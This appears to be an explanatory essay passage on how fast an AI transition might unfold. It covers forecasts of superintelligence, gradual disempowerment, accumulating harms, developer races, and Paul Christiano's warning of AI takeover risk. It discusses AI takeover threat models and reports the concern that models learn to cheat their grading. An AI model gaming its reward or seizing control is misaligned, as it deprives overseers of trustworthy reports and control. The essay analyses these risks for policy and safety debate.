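In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as giving a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. This is not quite the same as a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, because a superintelligence might exist for several years before the economy doubled in a single year. But people would still not have had the early economic warning that made a slow takeoff seem safer.

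Ordinary economic growth does not prove that powerful AI is far away. Sarma and colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before the gains appear in the statistics. Ordinary growth is therefore consistent with a technology that will never matter much, one that will matter in twenty years, or one that is about to matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues think this dispute may be hard to settle gradually, since today's figures fit both fast and slow diffusion.

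People who study the same evidence still disagree about the next few years, though less than they used to. The economist Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that both consider this a fairly small difference, because even a 20 per cent chance warrants a serious plan. Erdil's central estimate for full automation is 2040. Patel has long argued that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, but he repeats in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

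### How long "slow" might last

A takeoff that counts as slow can still leave governments very little time to act. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She imagines that by 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would then happen in each calendar year.

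On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months with little visible effect on the physical world, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the factories and laboratories that supply it, so the acceleration is more gradual and people can see it coming. Even then, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who dismiss the danger think automated science would only make research a little faster or keep it from slowing down, which is a smaller change than either view predicts.

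"Gradual" has two different meanings in this debate. Narayanan and Kapoor mean decades, long enough for a generation of officials, teachers and lawyers to learn from experience. Christiano's slow takeoff might last seven years, as in the first table above. Reassuring precedents from transitions that took decades, such as people eventually learning to make electricity safe, may not apply to one that short.

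### What extra time allows

More time helps people most directly by giving them more chances to correct mistakes. Suppose developers need six months to find and repair a batch of faults, and each round removes half of those that remain. A one-year transition allows two rounds and leaves a quarter of the faults, while a four-year transition allows eight rounds and leaves fewer than one in two hundred. This is too optimistic as a forecast, because new models bring new faults and some faults stay hidden. But it shows why an extra year or two could matter a great deal, even though it is short compared with the decades electricity took to spread.

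A longer transition also produces more warnings from a wider range of systems. As Alexander describes it, a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious to governments before the situation became desperate.

A gradual transition also gives knowledge time to spread. A safety method that one company discovers helps only that company until others hear of it, test it and adopt it. Insurers, courts and engineers outside AI also learn from seeing a technology in use. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods from other fields that could help control AI, including circuit breakers, limits on which files a program can open, and designs that let people reverse what it has done. Companies can adopt such methods without waiting for a complete theory of how AI minds work, but they need time to find out which ones work in real use.

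People might waste the extra time that a gradual transition gives them. Yudkowsky wrote his replies during the COVID-19 pandemic, which came in fairly predictable waves. He complained that governments were letting regulators keep working slowly and weren't rushing to build more vaccine factories. He thought people who imagined the world waking up to AI were imagining governments that would act as they themselves would. England's slow response to its second wave supports him. But people also came out of the first wave with tests, treatments and computer models that nobody had in March 2020, so the extra year helped a lot even though it was used badly.

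A smooth transition may also start earlier than a sharp one. In the example with ten years of research remaining, early help from AI made powerful AI arrive five years sooner. People in that world would have fewer years overall but would spend several of them alongside capable AI. Whether this is better depends on how much of the necessary work they can do before capable AI exists. Safety researchers can do more when they have strong models to study, while a legislature needs about as many months either way.

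### Losing influence a little at a time

A slow transition could also end badly without any sudden failure. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever rebelled. Governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy. They also do so because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers.

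AI could remove these needs one by one. Suppose a government raises most of its revenue from taxes on wages. As AI takes over more work, the revenue comes instead from a few AI companies, and ministers have more reason to please those companies than to educate or protect the public. The public could vote for a change, but if AI systems also write most of the news, advise voters and staff the police, people may find it harder to know what to vote for or to make officials obey the result. A country that refused these changes might fall behind its competitors, so each step could look sensible to the people who took it.

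This would not produce the usual kind of warning shot. Nobody would find a rogue system to switch off, and many people might be richer than before. It could still be irreversible, because people would have lost the means to restore their earlier position.

It may not go that far. Some states already depend on oil, a source of wealth that needs few workers. Several of them are dictatorships, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. People who own shares, vote and control the courts can also pass laws to keep those powers while they still have them. Norway's example is most encouraging for countries with strong institutions, though no country has yet stopped needing its people's labour altogether.

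A longer transition gives people more time to notice that they are losing influence and organise against it, but also more time to get used to each small loss. A sudden takeover would leave no time for either, though it might meet more resistance if it did not succeed quickly.

### Harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which AI causes many smaller harms that together weaken society. Manipulation erodes people's trust in one another, cyberattacks damage essential services, and economic shocks make governments less stable. Then an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

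A simple model shows how this could happen without any large accident. Suppose AI causes ten units of damage a year and people repair a fifth of whatever damage has built up. The total levels off at 50. If AI starts causing twenty units a year, the total heads towards 100 and passes 80 in the fifth year. If society breaks down at 80, it would collapse that year, even though no single year added more than twenty units.

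Each harm in this story is survivable, so trial and error could work on every one separately and still fail overall if damage arrives faster than people can repair it. A slower transition should help if it means fewer new harms each year, but not if companies release dangerous products at the same rate for longer. Kasirzadeh's argument is difficult to test, because societies have often absorbed several crises at once and nobody knows how much damage would be too much. But it is a good reason not to judge safety only by whether a single disaster has happened.

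### More developers and more racing

A slow transition would give other developers time to catch up with the leader, so many companies and countries would have powerful AI, and competition between them would decide much of what happened. In a very fast transition, as Alexander notes, whoever built the first transformative AI would control the process, for better or worse, and could take every precaution without having to persuade any government.

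More developers mean more chances of a serious mistake. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 23 per cent. But five developers of similar strength can check one another, and none is likely to gain a decisive lead, so the danger that one of them takes over is lower. Whether having more developers is safer overall depends on whether one careless developer can do permanent harm before the others stop it.

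Narayanan and Kapoor think governments already know how to deal with races of this kind. Competition once made steamboats, mines and meatpacking dangerous because companies did not bear the cost of their accidents until regulation forced them to. They argue that the safest self-driving car companies did best. Waymo was cautious and led the field, while Cruise, which had a worse safety record, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. These pressures work when a company can survive an accident and pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a reckless company going out of business would be little consolation if it had also destroyed civilisation. They also leave out military AI, where governments are least likely to accept delay.

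Whether a slow transition is safer also depends on why it is slow. If powerful AI is hard to build, everyone has to wait, but if one country slows its own companies, its rivals can use the time to catch up or to steal technology they cannot build themselves. In Patel's interview, Christiano argued that AI companies should pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China might steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American companies would then find it much harder to slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

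### Christiano's warning

For years Christiano was the main defender of the view that the transition would be gradual enough to learn from. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading. He founded and heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

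The warning is more consistent with his earlier argument than it might seem. He always gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance, and he never claimed that a slow one would be safe. A gradual transition gives people opportunities to fix their methods, but he thinks they have not yet done so. He expects repairing known faults and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no current approach, on its own, better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and his hope rests partly on AI systems solving the problem during the explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts his estimate at a 50 per cent chance of disaster if the companies press ahead as fast as they can.

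Narayanan and Kapoor would object to taking drastic measures based on such estimates. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, emergency controls could concentrate it in a few hands and make society less able to cope with its ordinary harms. They prefer policies that would help whether or not AI is a normal technology, such as gathering better evidence about AI and strengthening defences against attacks. But these policies take time to work. Three years would not have been enough for the European Union, which took three years and eight months from the release of ChatGPT to start enforcing its rules for models of that kind.
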